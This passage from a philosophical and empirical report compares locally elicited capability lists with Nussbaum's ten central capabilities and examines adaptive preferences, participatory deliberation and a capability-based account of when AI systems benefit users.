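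The dimensions resemble some of the headings from Malawi, and asking about sleep was thoughtful. But the abstract mentions no stage at which women in Assam chose or revised the dimensions. Answering a survey about their lives is different from deciding what it should cover. Unless such a stage took place, the index is evidence of how women in Assam fare on the researchers' list, and its resemblance to the Malawian headings doesn't show that women in the two places value the same things.

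## How closely the local lists match the central list

The people in the studies so far mostly valued things that are on Nussbaum's list. Almost every local list includes friends and family and having fun, and all of them include safety in some form. But hardly anyone mentioned animals or nature, and no group clearly asked for what Nussbaum calls practical reason. The match is harder to quantify because it depends so much on the rule for matching. The children's list from Florence and Nussbaum's list agree completely under one rule and by less than half under another.

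### Six local lists against Nussbaum's ten

The table below is this report's own comparison. It uses the short wording of Nussbaum's items from the opening section, where several items have two or three parts. Bodily health, for example, covers health, food and shelter.

A clear match means the local list covers at least half the parts of Nussbaum's item. A partial match means it covers fewer parts or touches on the item only indirectly, for example when researchers report that they filed remarks about it under another heading.

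| Nussbaum's item | South Africa (Clark) | Florence, child delegates | England, children | England, adults | Britain, older people | Malawi, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Life | None | Clear | None | None | None | None |
| 2. Bodily health | Clear | Clear | Partial | Partial | None | Clear |
| 3. Bodily integrity | Clear | Clear | Partial | Partial | Partial | Clear |
| 4. Senses, imagination and thought | Clear | Clear | Clear | None | None | Clear |
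| 5. Emotions | Partial | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Partial |
| 6. Practical reason | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 7. Affiliation | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| 8. Other species | None | None | None | Partial | None | None |
| 9. Play | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear | None |
| 10. Control over one's environment | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | None | Clear |

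The South African column uses what people named in the interviews and the reasons they gave for valuing things like housing and sport, which Clark summarizes in his 2005 article. These include shelter, safety, self-respect, curiosity and daydreaming. The column doesn't use Clark's own final list because, according to Robeyns' review *Visions Of Development*, he built it partly from his fieldwork and partly from lists that other writers on development had already published. Comparing that list with Nussbaum's would partly mean comparing philosophers with one another.

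"None" is weaker evidence in this column than in the others because Clark chose most of the goods and activities he asked about. If he had included dogs or gardens, his respondents might have talked a lot about other species.

The table leaves out Wolff and de-Shalit's list because it started from Nussbaum's ten capabilities, and the equality commission's list because it started from treaties. It also leaves out the Yawuru survey, because the survey used many specific indicators rather than a short set of headings.

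Of the 60 cells, 27 are clear matches, 16 are partial and 17 are blank. Florence has the most clear matches, with seven out of ten, but Biggeri used Nussbaum's list when he drew up the Florence categories. The other five lists average four clear matches each, or nearly seven if partial matches are included.

Several cells are debatable. The Malawian women's list counts as a clear match for control over one's environment because it includes asset ownership and business opportunities, although it has nothing on voting. Treating the English adults' "enjoyment and pleasure" as play is a little generous. Their one item on love, friendship and support counts under both emotions and affiliation because Nussbaum's items overlap.

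### Coverage of the Florence list, worked through

Comparing two lists gives two coverage figures, one for each direction. For Florence, these are the share of Nussbaum's ten capabilities that appear among the children's fourteen categories and the share of those fourteen categories that appear among her ten.

Under a lenient rule, where any overlap counts as a match and several items can share a counterpart, both figures are 100 per cent. "Time autonomy and projects" matches practical reason because both involve planning, and freedom from exploitation overlaps with decent treatment at work, which is part of Nussbaum's tenth item. Even "other species" has a match, because one of the children's categories includes living in a pleasant environment.

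Six pairs would match under a strict rule that requires both items to have the same main idea and allows each item to be used only once.

| Children's category | Nussbaum's item |
|---|---|
| Life and physical health | Bodily health |
| Love and care | Emotions |
| Bodily integrity and safety | Bodily integrity |
| Education | Senses, imagination and thought |
| Social relations | Affiliation |
| Leisure activities | Play |

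The result is much lower in both directions.

| Rule | Nussbaum's items with a counterpart | Children's categories with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 of 10 (100%) | 14 of 14 (100%) |
| Strict | 6 of 10 (60%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

Both rows of this table describe the same interviews. A writer could therefore report 100 per cent to show that the children agree with Nussbaum, or 43 per cent to show that they disagree.

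The strict rule exaggerates the disagreement, because most of the eight categories it excludes are on Nussbaum's list as parts of larger items. She includes shelter under bodily health and free movement under bodily integrity. Her text also covers respect, religion and taking part in public decisions. If categories can share an item on her list, these five count as matches, and the list matches 11 of the children's 14 categories, or 79 per cent. In the other direction, the seven clear matches in the first table make up 70 per cent of her list. These middle figures seem the fairest, though another coder could reasonably judge some matches differently.

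Coverage also gives every item the same weight, however many people named it. The children's unprompted answers fell into the fourteen categories 316 times, going by the percentages that Biggeri and colleagues report. The strict rule matches only six of the fourteen categories, but those six account for 237 of the 316, or 75 per cent, and include the five that children named most often.

### What the local lists leave out

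The item "other species" has the least support. Five of the six lists omit it, and the sixth is only a partial match, because some English adults talked about pets and the countryside but the researchers filed these remarks under enjoyment. Nussbaum is less confident about this item than about the others, and the table partly justifies that. But the Yawuru ranked managing land and sea country almost level with jobs among their pressing issues, so a survey in Broome alone would have made this one of the best supported items on her list.

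Practical reason has no clear match in any local list. Five lists include something about making one's own choices, such as the English adults' autonomy or the Malawian women's control over personal matters, but none of them includes forming a conception of the good or thinking critically about how to live. This may be because few people would describe what they want in those terms. A woman who thought for months before leaving a job she hated has used practical reason, but if an interviewer asks her what matters in life, she is more likely to mention the new job.

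Political participation is also rare. Only the Florence list has anything close to it, in a children's category that combines having a fair share of influence with receiving information. Of the 104 delegates at the political congress there, 14 named it. In England, the researchers contributed to the gap by deciding against an item on living in a just world after several people had raised the subject.

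Living a life of normal length is missing from every list except the children's. People in Malawi and South Africa probably left it out because they took survival for granted as a condition of everything else, or thought they had covered it by mentioning health. Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees, who were shown a list that included life, ranked life among the six most important items. When people leave an item out of their answer to an open question, that is therefore only weak evidence that they would reject it.

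### What they add

The best-supported addition is peace of mind. It came up in every discussion in Malawi and among the reasons South Africans gave for wanting a good house. The English adults' wish to feel settled and secure is similar, as is the older people's item on security. The full text of Nussbaum's item on emotions partly covers this by mentioning fear and anxiety, but her list has no heading for freedom from everyday worry about money.

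Achievement has good support too. English adults wanted achievement and progress, English children wanted to do well at things that mattered to them, and the women in Malawi wanted to prosper. A defender of Nussbaum could say it isn't on her list because a government can give everyone the chance to learn the violin but can't ensure that they all play well.

Income and work are harder to interpret. Nussbaum includes seeking employment and holding property, but not having an income. Clark's South African respondents named jobs and income, and the Malawian list includes safety nets and the ability to cope with shocks. This shows that poor people want economic security and that Nussbaum's list barely covers it. It doesn't show that they value income for its own sake, because Clark's question invited people to name useful things and the Malawian researchers deliberately didn't separate means from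 ends. When the English researchers did separate them, money and work disappeared from their list.

Happiness appears as a heading in Malawi, as enjoyment in Britain, and as a reason for buying clothes in South Africa. Nussbaum's list includes pleasure under senses, imagination and thought, but it has no obvious place for satisfaction with one's life as a whole, which the Malawian women valued.

The evidence that local lists add religion and status to the central list is weaker. Only the Florence list has a heading for religion, and only four children named anything that fitted it. Alkire's discussions in Pakistan also had a heading for religion, but she supplied it herself. Nussbaum already protects religion under two of her items. Her list doesn't include status, but of these six groups, only the South Africans clearly asked for it.

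### How a study's method can produce agreement

Two lists can match because the people behind them value the same things, or because of how researchers wrote the headings, chose the categories, asked the questions or sorted the answers.

A Swedish project shows how much a broad heading can cover. *Towards capability-adjusted life years in public health and social welfare* describes a survey in which people ranked ten capabilities supplied by the researchers. To check that the ten were capabilities, the researchers compared them with Nussbaum's and gave the following pairs as examples.

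| Nussbaum's items | Swedish capabilities |
|---|---|
| Bodily health; bodily integrity | Health; security |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Knowledge; political resources |
| Other species | Living environment |
| Play | Time; social relations; occupation |
| Control over one's environment | Housing; financial situation |

Each of the ten Swedish capabilities is paired here with an item on Nussbaum's list, but the pairs use only six of her ten items. The four left over are life, emotions, practical reason and affiliation.

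Some of the pairs are surprising. Social relations would fit affiliation much better than play, and political resources would fit better with control over one's environment, where Nussbaum puts political participation. Other species is matched only with "living environment", yet someone can have a quiet, clean neighbourhood without any interest in animals. The researchers call their comparison pragmatic, and it may be good enough for their purpose. But if occupation can count as play, almost any capability could probably match something.

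**Categories taken from Nussbaum.** A local list that borrows from Nussbaum's will resemble it whatever the respondents think. Biggeri and colleagues hoped that a bottom-up method "would not impose any external, and hence debatable, value judgment", but their categories came partly from Nussbaum. The Florence list is the only one in the table that matches Nussbaum's capability of life, and it does so because Biggeri defined the health category to include "a life of normal length". A girl who told her interviewer that children should be healthy would have counted as support for that phrase without saying anything about how long people live.

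Biggeri and colleagues also mention an earlier study of children's well-being by Di Tommaso, who selected seven of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. This method guarantees that the list covers 70 per cent of Nussbaum's, whatever children themselves value.

People approve of far more things when asked about them than they name unprompted, as the Florence children did with mobility. A list of everything that most of the children rated as important would include all fourteen categories and strictly match six of Nussbaum's ten items. A list of only what at least a quarter of them named without help would include four categories and match four of her items. Only the lower figure doesn't depend on the interviewer's list, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, since people forget things.

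Researchers can also create a match when they sort the answers into categories (coding), as when the Florence team merged the children's new categories into the original fourteen. If the team had kept four of the new categories separate, and none of them had a counterpart on Nussbaum's list, her list would have covered 78 per cent of the children's list (14 of 18) under the lenient rule instead of 100 per cent.

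Coding can hide agreement between the lists as well as create it. The English adults' remarks about pets would have clearly matched "other species" on the central list if the researchers had given them a heading. The adults also talked a good deal about their health, but the table shows only a partial match because the researchers treated health as an influence on a good life, not as part of it.

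Coding is probably the easiest of these four problems to address. A team could have two people, one of whom has never seen Nussbaum's list, code the same answers separately, and then publish both results. The difference between the results would show how much of the match came from the coder.

With these caveats, the evidence for affiliation looks strongest. Affiliation has a clear match on all six lists, including those from Malawi and England, whose researchers began with open questions and coded the answers in nearly opposite ways. Play has a clear match on five lists, but nothing on the Malawian list corresponds to it.

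### Agreeing on the items but not on their order

Two groups can accept the same list but have very different priorities. The Swedish respondents put health first, followed by social relations and their financial situation, with knowledge lower down. The children in Florence put education first by a wide margin, and people in South Africa talked about jobs, housing, education and income. A researcher who checked only whether each group valued education would find agreement everywhere and miss these different priorities.

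People's circumstances explain some of this. *An initiative to develop capability-adjusted life years in Sweden (CALY-SWE)*, another paper from the Swedish project, points out that formal political freedom is already equally distributed in a democracy like Sweden, and that schooling there is free. An adult who finished school twenty years ago may think education is extremely important and still rank it below her health because she worries about her health. The child delegates were all involved in promoting education for every child.

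The paper concludes that researchers should choose capabilities to suit the setting, within limits set by universal principles. It also suggests that Sen and Nussbaum developed their ideas mainly with low-income countries in mind. That is an odd claim about Nussbaum, who criticizes the United States for not recognizing a right to health care, but the point about settings is sound. A list meant to show who is badly off in Sweden can leave out something that everyone there already has, but a list of what governments owe their citizens must still include it, because a government could take it away.

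Even a single group's order of priorities can be uncertain. In the Swedish survey, the exact order of the seven lower-ranked capabilities depended on how the researchers combined the individual rankings. Suppose, for example, that five people rank ten capabilities. Two put security first and three put it last, while all five put housing fifth. Counting first places puts security ahead of housing by two to none, because this method favours what a minority cares about intensely. Averaging the ranks puts housing ahead, at 5 against 6.4 for security, because nobody ranked housing low.

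These differences don't count against Nussbaum's list, since she doesn't rank the ten items. But a council with money for one project has to put something first, and knowing that everyone accepts all ten won't help it choose.

### Surveys that test Nussbaum's list directly

Asking people whether they agree with Nussbaum's ten items is more direct than comparing their finished lists with hers.

Of the field studies, Clark's South African survey comes closest to showing how well the lists match. He concluded that most people would probably endorse "most (but not all)" of the capabilities that scholars like Sen and Nussbaum advocate. According to Robeyns, Clark meant his first, open question to test whether people would value all the capabilities on Nussbaum's list. That question didn't show people her items, but a later part of the survey asked them to rate a list that included capabilities.

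Clark's qualified verdict applies to an old version of the list, which Nussbaum published in 1995. It also combines her capabilities with Sen's examples, so it doesn't show how well her ten did by themselves. Respondents gave their approval easily in these interviews, and most thought well even of advertising.

Wolff and de-Shalit's interviews in Britain and Israel used the later list and let people add to it. The interviews covered only disadvantaged people and their service providers, so they can't show what share of either country's population would accept the ten capabilities.

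Other studies use Nussbaum's list in a survey without testing whether its items are the right ones. *Psychometric properties of the measure of achieved capabilities in homeless services* describes a questionnaire that measures which of her ten capabilities people who use homeless services have achieved. The researchers adapted it from one for mental health services. It could help a hostel find out whether its residents feel safe or have any say in their lives. But a man who lacks contact with nature would get the same low score for it whether he misses it badly or doesn't care about it at all.

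The studies from 2025 and 2026 described earlier had other aims too, and none of them asked people to judge Nussbaum's ten.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. A researcher could ask half of a random sample an open question and show the other half a list that mixes Nussbaum's items with others, such as being admired or being richer than one's neighbours. If people approved of the added items almost as often as Nussbaum's, their approval of hers would mean little. The researcher could also ask people which items they would remove, which almost none of these studies did.

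She would also have to ask what governments owe people, because Nussbaum claims that they owe people these capabilities, and none of the six lists covers that question. Someone may think laughing with her friends is the best part of her life and still not want the state involved in it. The CALY-SWE paper places emotions and leisure quite far from the decisions a society makes together. Emotions and play are among the best matched items in the table, yet they might get the least support in a survey that asked what every government must guarantee.

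## Adapted preferences, local power and who has the last word

Even if a village's list matched Nussbaum's item for item, a sceptic could say that the villagers had named only what they had learned to hope for, or what the most powerful person at the meeting wanted, and the match couldn't rule out either possibility. If the lists differed, someone would have to decide which one a government should follow, and comparing them wouldn't settle that.

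### Sour grapes and a wife's letter

Jon Elster explained adaptive preferences with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes they are sour. An unconscious process lowers the fox's opinion of the grapes because he can't have them, and Elster calls the resulting preference irrational for that reason. On this definition, a woman who calmly decides to stop hoping for a house she can't afford has not formed an adaptive preference.

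Sen uses the idea more broadly, to include poor people who limit their desires to what seems realistic, whether or not they notice.

Nussbaum opens her chapter on adapted preferences with a story by Rabindranath Tagore, in which a doctor is upset by the filth in the women's quarters of a house and assumes that the women suffer constantly. The wife who narrates the story writes that it rarely occurred to her that she was deprived. She adds that if a woman has to accept injustice anyway, it may hurt less not to notice it.

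The two Indian women whose lives Nussbaum describes had adapted to different degrees. Vasanti thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, though she didn't yet think of it as violating her rights. Jayamma's husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework, and she didn't think this was wrong. An interviewer who asked both women what they would change might have heard about the violence but not the wages.

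This kind of adaptation is hard to test for, because an interviewer can't observe how a preference was formed. But she can check whether people who have less also say that people need less.

### The "Essentials of Life" survey

Clark and Qizilbash (2007) made this comparison in *Core Poverty, Vagueness and Adaptation*, using a survey of 941 adults interviewed in three poor communities in South Africa in June and July 2001.

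| Place | Who lived there | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kwanonqaba | Mostly black African residents of a township beside Mossel Bay; those with jobs were mainly wage labourers | 568 |
| Murraysburg | The mostly coloured community that Clark had also surveyed in 1998 | 313 |
| Khubus | About 800 people in an isolated village, most of them descendants of the Nama, who mined diamonds or herded sheep and goats | 60 |

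The interviewers visited households at regular intervals and used a table to select one adult from each. They didn't replace anyone who was out, and only 25 people refused. The results are therefore good evidence about these three places, although adults under 35 were probably under-represented.

Clark's 1998 survey had asked about the things that make a good life. Clark and Qizilbash's new survey asked about the bare essentials "without which A PERSON cannot cope or manage at all". They wanted respondents to think beyond their own situation. They thought a 1993 national survey, which asked what the government could do to help most, had encouraged people to give a wish list and forget needs they had already met. They also avoided the word "poverty" because it might have insulted people.

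The questionnaire had three parts.

1. The interviewer asked an open question about the most basic aspects of life and encouraged the respondent to give four answers, without suggesting any. The respondent then said how much of each a person needs to "get by" and how much to "live well".
2. The interviewer read out 20 items, such as housing, freedom and leisure. The respondent said whether each was necessary to get by and, for some of them, chose the minimum level from a set of options.
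3. The interviewer recorded the respondent's own housing, schooling and other living conditions.

Asked the open question, more than 400 people named each of housing, food, water, work and money. Freedom came only 23rd out of 30 categories, and respect tied for 24th. But when interviewers read out the list, 96 per cent said freedom was necessary to get by, and 95 per cent said the same of self-worth and respect. Leisure was the least popular item, and 87 per cent approved of it. The children in Florence had also approved of far more things than they named.

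Clark and Qizilbash call an item a core dimension of poverty if at least 95 per cent of respondents endorse it, after rounding. Twelve of the 20 items qualified, including religion and freedom as well as water and housing. Clark and Qizilbash acknowledge that the cut-off is partly arbitrary. None would qualify at 99 per cent, and 18 would at 90 per cent.

Economic resources missed the cut-off by less than one percentage point. In *Core Poverty and Extreme Vulnerability in South Africa*, an earlier paper on the survey, Clark and Qizilbash took this as a sign that core poverty is about basic needs and capabilities and may have little to do with money. That is a lot to conclude from such a small gap, especially as money was among the five things people named most often without prompting.

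### How much a person needs to get by

According to the earlier paper, some South Africans set "very tough standards for someone to qualify as poor". This means they put the minimum so low that only someone extremely badly off would fall below it.

The table gives the most common answer about what a person needs to get by, and the lowest answer that about 5 per cent or more of respondents gave.

| | Most common answer | Lowest answer with about 5% support |
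|---|---|---|
| Housing | A house or flat (37%) | A shack (36%) |
| Water | Piped to the premises (67%) | A dam or standing water (5%) |
| Health care | A clinic, public hospital or shop (78%) | A traditional healer, relative or friend (12%) |
| Work | Full-time casual work (46%) | Part-time casual work (17%) |
| Education | Matric, the school-leaving certificate (47%) | Some primary school (10%) |

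The tough standards come from the right-hand column. Clark and Qizilbash want to identify people who are poor beyond reasonable doubt, so they count someone as definitely poor only if she falls below every level that more than a small minority of respondents accepts. A family in a shack doesn't count as definitely poor in housing, because over a third of respondents thought a person could get by in one.

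Most respondents asked for much more than these minimums. Eighty-five per cent said a person needs a flush toilet, and 56 per cent said a person needs at least matric. They don't sound like people who have stopped expecting anything, although the answers on shacks are a partial exception.

Poverty is still common under the low minimums. Nobody was working in 29.5 per cent of South African households in 1993, and Clark and Qizilbash count all of these households as core poor. This is more than the 25.4 per cent that the economist Stephan Klasen had classed as most deprived using a broader index.

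### Whether people with less asked for less

One of Clark and Qizilbash's two tests for adaptation compared people's answers to open and closed questions. People named basic things first and later approved of less basic ones such as leisure, as they might if they had forgotten to want them. But the interviewers had asked for only the four most basic things, so most people would have left out leisure anyway.

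The other test compared what people had with what they thought a person needs.

| Opinion | People who had less | People who had more |
|---|---|---|
| A shack is enough to get by | 67% of those living in shacks | 26% of those living in houses or flats |
| A person needs a clinic or better | 88% of those who had no care in their last serious illness | 88% of those who went to a clinic, public hospital or shop |
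| A person needs at least matric | 48% of those who never went to school | 71% of those with matric |

Clark and Qizilbash think the housing result suggests adaptation but doesn't prove it. In the earlier paper, they pointed out that about half of the people who accepted a shack lived in houses, so adaptation can't be the whole explanation. It may still be part of it, because people living in shacks were much more likely to accept one, and the sample included far fewer of them than people living in houses.

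But even this large difference may not reflect adapted preferences. The interviewers asked whether a person can get by in a shack, and someone who has lived in one for ten years knows that it is possible. She may still badly want a house. Her answer about what a person needs to live *well* would be more revealing. The interviewers asked about this in the first part, but the two papers don't compare those answers with people's own housing.

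People in the other types of housing also tended to choose what they already had. Three-quarters of those in wendy houses (small wooden sheds) said a wendy house was enough, and almost half of those in houses or flats said a person needs a house or flat. If living in a shack can make someone underestimate what people need, living in a house can presumably make someone overestimate it.

The result on health care is the clearest evidence against adaptation. People who had gone without treatment set almost exactly the same standard as those who had been to a clinic, and only 3 of the 474 said a person could manage with no health care. However, the survey didn't record how long anyone had been deprived. Clark and Qizilbash say that a serious test would have to separate people who had gone without treatment once from those who had never had a doctor within reach.

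They also conclude that the education results don't suggest adaptation, but I think the results are less clear. Remarkably, almost half of the people who had never been to school said matric was necessary, but the figure was 23 points higher among those who had matric. A third of those who left in standard 8 or 9 thought standard 8 was enough, a larger share than in any other group. This pattern resembles the one in housing but is weaker.

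*Core Poverty, Basic Capabilities and Vagueness*, another paper on the survey, is less cautious and says there is evidence that respondents adapted. People's own circumstances probably influenced their answers, strongly on housing and hardly at all on health care. A researcher therefore can't dismiss everything poor people say as the product of poverty, but she should check each topic separately.

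### When to question a preference

The philosopher Serene Khader offers a way of deciding which preferences to question. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book of the same name in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences must be irrational or unconscious. She thinks a preference is adaptive if it meets three conditions:

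- it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, meaning a minimally good human life
- the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing
- we believe that she might change it if she examined it and her conditions improved

The third condition is useful because researchers can test it without guessing at unconscious processes. They can discuss the preference with the person and see what happens when her conditions change.

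Khader also describes three mistakes that outsiders make, one of which is to treat a choice as a settled preference when the person is only making the best of a bad situation. For example, Jayamma may have kept quiet about her pay because complaining would have cost her the job, in which case higher pay would help her more than a course on her rights. Nussbaum may still be right that Jayamma saw nothing wrong with her pay, but her silence doesn't prove it.

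A second mistake is to overlook trade-offs. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband. She may know the danger but depend on him for income and fear his anger. The third is to take an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. An outsider might pity a woman for living with her husband's parents when she is glad of the company and help with the children.

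Khader argues that people adapt their preferences selectively, so that a woman may accept less food than her husband and still insist on sending her daughters to school. The South African results fit this quite well, since people accepted low standards for housing but not for health care. The reviewer agrees that the point is important but doubts that Nussbaum or Sen overlooked it.

Khader wants an outsider who finds a preference that seems adaptive to discuss it with the person who holds it, so that they can work out together what would improve that person's life. She defends this against the charge of cultural imperialism by keeping the idea of flourishing vague and letting people fill in the details. She admits that the hardest cases are people who still don't prefer to flourish after such a discussion.

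The reviewer's more basic objection concerns autonomy. Khader denies that people with adaptive preferences lack it, partly because treating them as if they did would lead to disrespectful policies. The reviewer replies that a claim can be true even if acting on it would be disrespectful. I would add that Khader's first condition requires some account of a flourishing life, even a vague one. A researcher can use her test to decide how to raise a missing capability with a village, but needs at least a rough list to notice that it is missing.

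### Whose views a meeting records

People can also give misleading answers because of who is listening. *Participation: The New Tyranny?*, a 2001 book edited by Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari, collects criticisms of this kind. Crocker cites it among the works that exposed an anti-democratic side of participatory development.

Two of the book's criticisms apply directly to local lists. A group discussion may strengthen people who are already powerful, because once everyone has nodded, the headman's view is treated as what the village wants. The facilitator may also shape the answers without meaning to. The anthropologist David Mosse, one of the contributors, had worked on a farming project in western India where villagers learned to ask for what the project could supply, so staff could report that it was meeting local needs.

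The second problem is particularly hard to detect because nobody has to lie. If a charity is known for digging wells, a villager who wants both a well and a better road will sensibly ask it for the well. A researcher who compares her answer with Nussbaum's list will record a match with bodily health but won't learn that she also wants a better road.

One reply is to interview people separately, as Clark and Qizilbash did. This keeps neighbours from dominating, but researchers still can, because they choose the items and answer options. The most common answers to Clark and Qizilbash's open question also resembled the goals of the new government's Reconstruction and Development Programme, which may have influenced what people said.

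Crocker replies that the remedy for bad participation is better participation, and the philosopher Jay Drydyk takes the same position. Crocker describes practical measures, many of them from Archon Fung's work. Organizers can select participants at random or reserve places for women and excluded castes. They can also give the next turn to people who haven't spoken and brief those who know less about the subject.

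These measures work better against a talkative neighbour than against a landlord. A rule that lets a labourer speak first won't help her if she thinks her employer will hear what she said and dismiss her. A researcher could interview people privately before the meeting and compare their answers with the group's list. If half the women mention violence at home when they are alone and none does in the group, the list omits it because they won't raise it in front of others.

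### A list without women's political participation

Suppose a district council asks a village meeting which capabilities it should protect. The meeting lists clean water, a clinic, schooling for girls and boys, safe roads and freedom of worship. When the facilitator asks about women taking part in politics, the men say that politics is men's work, and none of the women disagrees.

The facilitator asked about this, but none of the 20 items in the 2001 survey was about voting or political influence. The closest item was taking part in community life, which 88 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men thought necessary to get by.

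Nussbaum would say that the council owes women political participation whatever the meeting decides. The women's silence in front of the men doesn't show an informed desire. A woman who sincerely lacks interest may choose not to vote, but the council should still give her the opportunity. In a passage that Crocker quotes, Nussbaum compares her list to the work of the international human rights movement. She offers the list for debate and lets each nation specify the details, but she won't leave its content for democratic debate to decide. She points out that democratic deliberation has so far dealt badly with violence against women.

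Sen would object first to the meeting, because he requires open discussion in which people can speak without fear, and this one may not have met that standard. He also counts political participation as both an end of development and a means to it. So he would probably want the women to have another chance to discuss the question, with people from elsewhere making the case for participation.

Sen's position is firmer on political participation than it would be on an item such as play, because public discussion gives a list its authority and depends on that participation. A meeting therefore can't use that authority to deny half the village a say in future meetings.

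Robeyns would want to know what the list was for. If the council only wanted to decide where to dig wells, it might not need an item on politics, though women should help to choose the sites. If it meant to compare the lives of women and men, leaving out politics would violate her rule that a list must include everything important, and her own list for that purpose includes political empowerment. Her criteria would also require the researcher to explain how she had made the list, including who had spoken. But they would give no guidance on what the council should do if the women then confirmed that they wanted no part in politics.

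### Claassen and Byskov

Rutger Claassen defends the philosopher's role in drawing up lists. In his view, a philosopher who argues for a list isn't ruling anyone, because she offers citizens a theory of justice that they can accept or reject. Villagers can ignore Nussbaum's book in a way that they can't ignore their own headman.

The example also supports Claassen because the village can't vote on whether women should vote without first deciding whether women may take part in that vote. Someone has to settle this by argument. But this reasoning wouldn't justify all of Nussbaum's list, since a village can hold a fair vote on whether to protect play or contact with nature.

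Claassen's defence also works best while the list is only a proposal. Nussbaum wants governments to write her capabilities into their constitutions, where a majority can't easily remove them. Citizens who had rejected her argument would then have to live under the list, unless they had agreed to the constitution.

Morten Fibieger Byskov proposes combining philosophical argument with the participation of the people concerned. In the village, a researcher could explain why she thinks political participation belongs on the list, and the women could discuss it among themselves before the whole village meets. She might learn that they already influence decisions through a savings group and would rather strengthen that group than stand for the council. A philosopher working alone would probably not think of this, and the women might not have mentioned it if nobody had asked about politics.

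Combining the two methods makes a mistake by either side less likely. The researcher and the women may still disagree, though, so the procedure also has to specify whose view prevails.

### Crocker's answer to Nussbaum

Crocker would normally give the last word to democratic deliberation, but he takes seriously the objection that this leaves the outcome too open. If power is unequal and nothing limits what a group may decide, educated people and men will win most of the arguments, and the result may be worse for women than a constitution containing Nussbaum's list.

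He replies that this compares real democracies with an ideal constitution. A constitution can guarantee women's political rights while officials ignore it, and unequal power threatens the rule of law as much as it threatens democracy. Women in the village might have had the vote for decades without this affecting who speaks at meetings.

Crocker also argues that constitutions come out of deliberation and change through it. He therefore wants philosophical theories, constitutions and democratic bodies to correct one another, and treats none of them as infallible. He thinks Nussbaum's refusal to allow trade-offs leaves citizens too little to decide. A community with a small budget may reasonably put personal security ahead of health care for now. Nussbaum does allow temporary priorities in poor countries, so she and Crocker disagree less about what the community should do than about whether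 it has done an injustice.

But even an inclusive democracy can treat people unjustly, and Crocker accepts that democrats may sometimes have to bypass or suspend it to prevent a great injustice. He denies that they need a philosopher's list to decide when. I don't find this convincing, because anyone who calls a democratic decision a great injustice must already have some idea of what people are owed. That idea may cover much less than Nussbaum's list, but they are using it for the same purpose, to judge what a democracy decides.

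### If the women freely refuse

Critics of deliberation also make the opposite complaint, that it restricts a community's freedom. They ask why outsiders should insist on discussion among equals if a village prefers to obey its elders.

Crocker first questions whether the village really prefers undemocratic rule. A small elite may be speaking for everyone, and nobody can find out what the villagers prefer unless they know about the alternatives and can discuss them freely. So a community needs some features of democracy even to reject democracy freely.

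If most people still reject it under those conditions, Crocker would accept their decision with regret. Those who disagree must have the right and the means to leave, and democratic communities should take them in. In the village, he would therefore let the women leave politics to the men if they had heard the arguments, had spoken without fear and could realistically live elsewhere.

Nussbaum would also let each woman stay out of politics, but she would keep the option open for all of them. Her position seems better to me here because the women's daughters had no part in the decision. A girl who grows up in the village and wants to stand for the council shouldn't have to move away because her mother's generation wasn't interested. Keeping the option open also places very little burden on the women who don't want it.

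### Whether fair deliberation is realistic

Crocker also considers the objection that fair deliberation can't happen in a world as unequal as ours, or that it would soon make the inequality worse. He answers with examples such as the Indian state of Kerala, where a coalition government gave local councils much more power in 1996, and Porto Alegre's participatory budget, which dates from 1989. Crocker says these reforms have redistributed power and opportunities, but he admits that many such institutions are recent experiments and that much more research is needed on how they affect people's lives.

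The examples show that large-scale deliberation is possible, but both began with a party in power that wanted it. The village has no such party, and its men may refuse to listen. For cases like this, Crocker relies on Fung, who allows people to use limited pressure to bring about deliberation. They should first assume that their opponents are sincere and try persuasion until reasonable efforts have failed. After that, they may use protest or public shaming, in proportion to how hostile the other side is and how unequal the power is.

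The women could start by asking for seats at the meeting and boycott the village's communal work only if the men kept refusing. This might succeed, but it would be risky for women who depend on their husbands for food and shelter. The council could reduce the risk by refusing to accept a list from any meeting that had excluded women. It would have to make that rule itself, before the village deliberated.

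## Asking users what benefits AI should bring

Like Oxfam in Pakistan, an AI company that asks people what they want from AI collects the answers and then makes the decision itself. Several organizations have run such exercises since 2025, some with far more respondents than any of the studies of capabilities. These exercises were not meant to produce lists of capabilities, but researchers in AI ethics have used capabilities to define when an AI system benefits someone, and their definition helps to show what a survey would have to find out.

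### Weak and meaningful benefit

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) complain that about half of the published frameworks for ethical AI don't mention benefit. Others describe it so loosely that a developer's income from selling a system could count as a benefit, even if the system doesn't work.

Their own account starts from Sen's idea that people differ in what they can do with the same goods, which they write as a formula:

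$$b = f(x;\ s, c)$$

Here $x$ is what a person has, including any AI system she can use. The variable $c$ stands for her characteristics, such as eyesight or literacy, and $s$ for the society she lives in. The function $f$ is the way she chooses to use what she has, and $b$ is the functionings she achieves. Her freedom consists of all the combinations of functionings she could achieve.

An AI system provides only a weak benefit if it gives a user an option that she likes but that makes no real difference to her life. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that lets her play music without finding her phone. A benefit is meaningful if it improves her access to the central capabilities (they use Nussbaum's list of ten) or helps her pursue goals that she endorses on reflection.

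They score each way of living on each of the person's goals and don't add up the scores. Suppose an older woman has two goals, seeing her friends and managing on her own, and can choose between two kinds of evening.

| Option | Company | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Her daughter cooks, and friends come to dinner | 3 | 1 |
| She eats a ready meal alone | 1 | 3 |

Neither option is better on both goals. A smart speaker adds music to either evening but doesn't change the scores, so its benefit is weak. An AI meal planner that lets her cook for her friends herself adds an option that scores 3 and 3. This option is at least as good as the other two on both goals, so the benefit is meaningful.

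Now suppose the planner leads her daughter to stop coming, and the best evening still open to the woman scores 2 for company and 3 for independence. Her total has risen from 4 to 5, but London and Heidari would not accept this, because they require a system to leave her, for each of the best lives she could have had before, an option at least as good on every goal. None of her remaining options offers as much company as the dinners did. They also forbid any interaction that leaves a person unable to live above the threshold on all the central capabilities.

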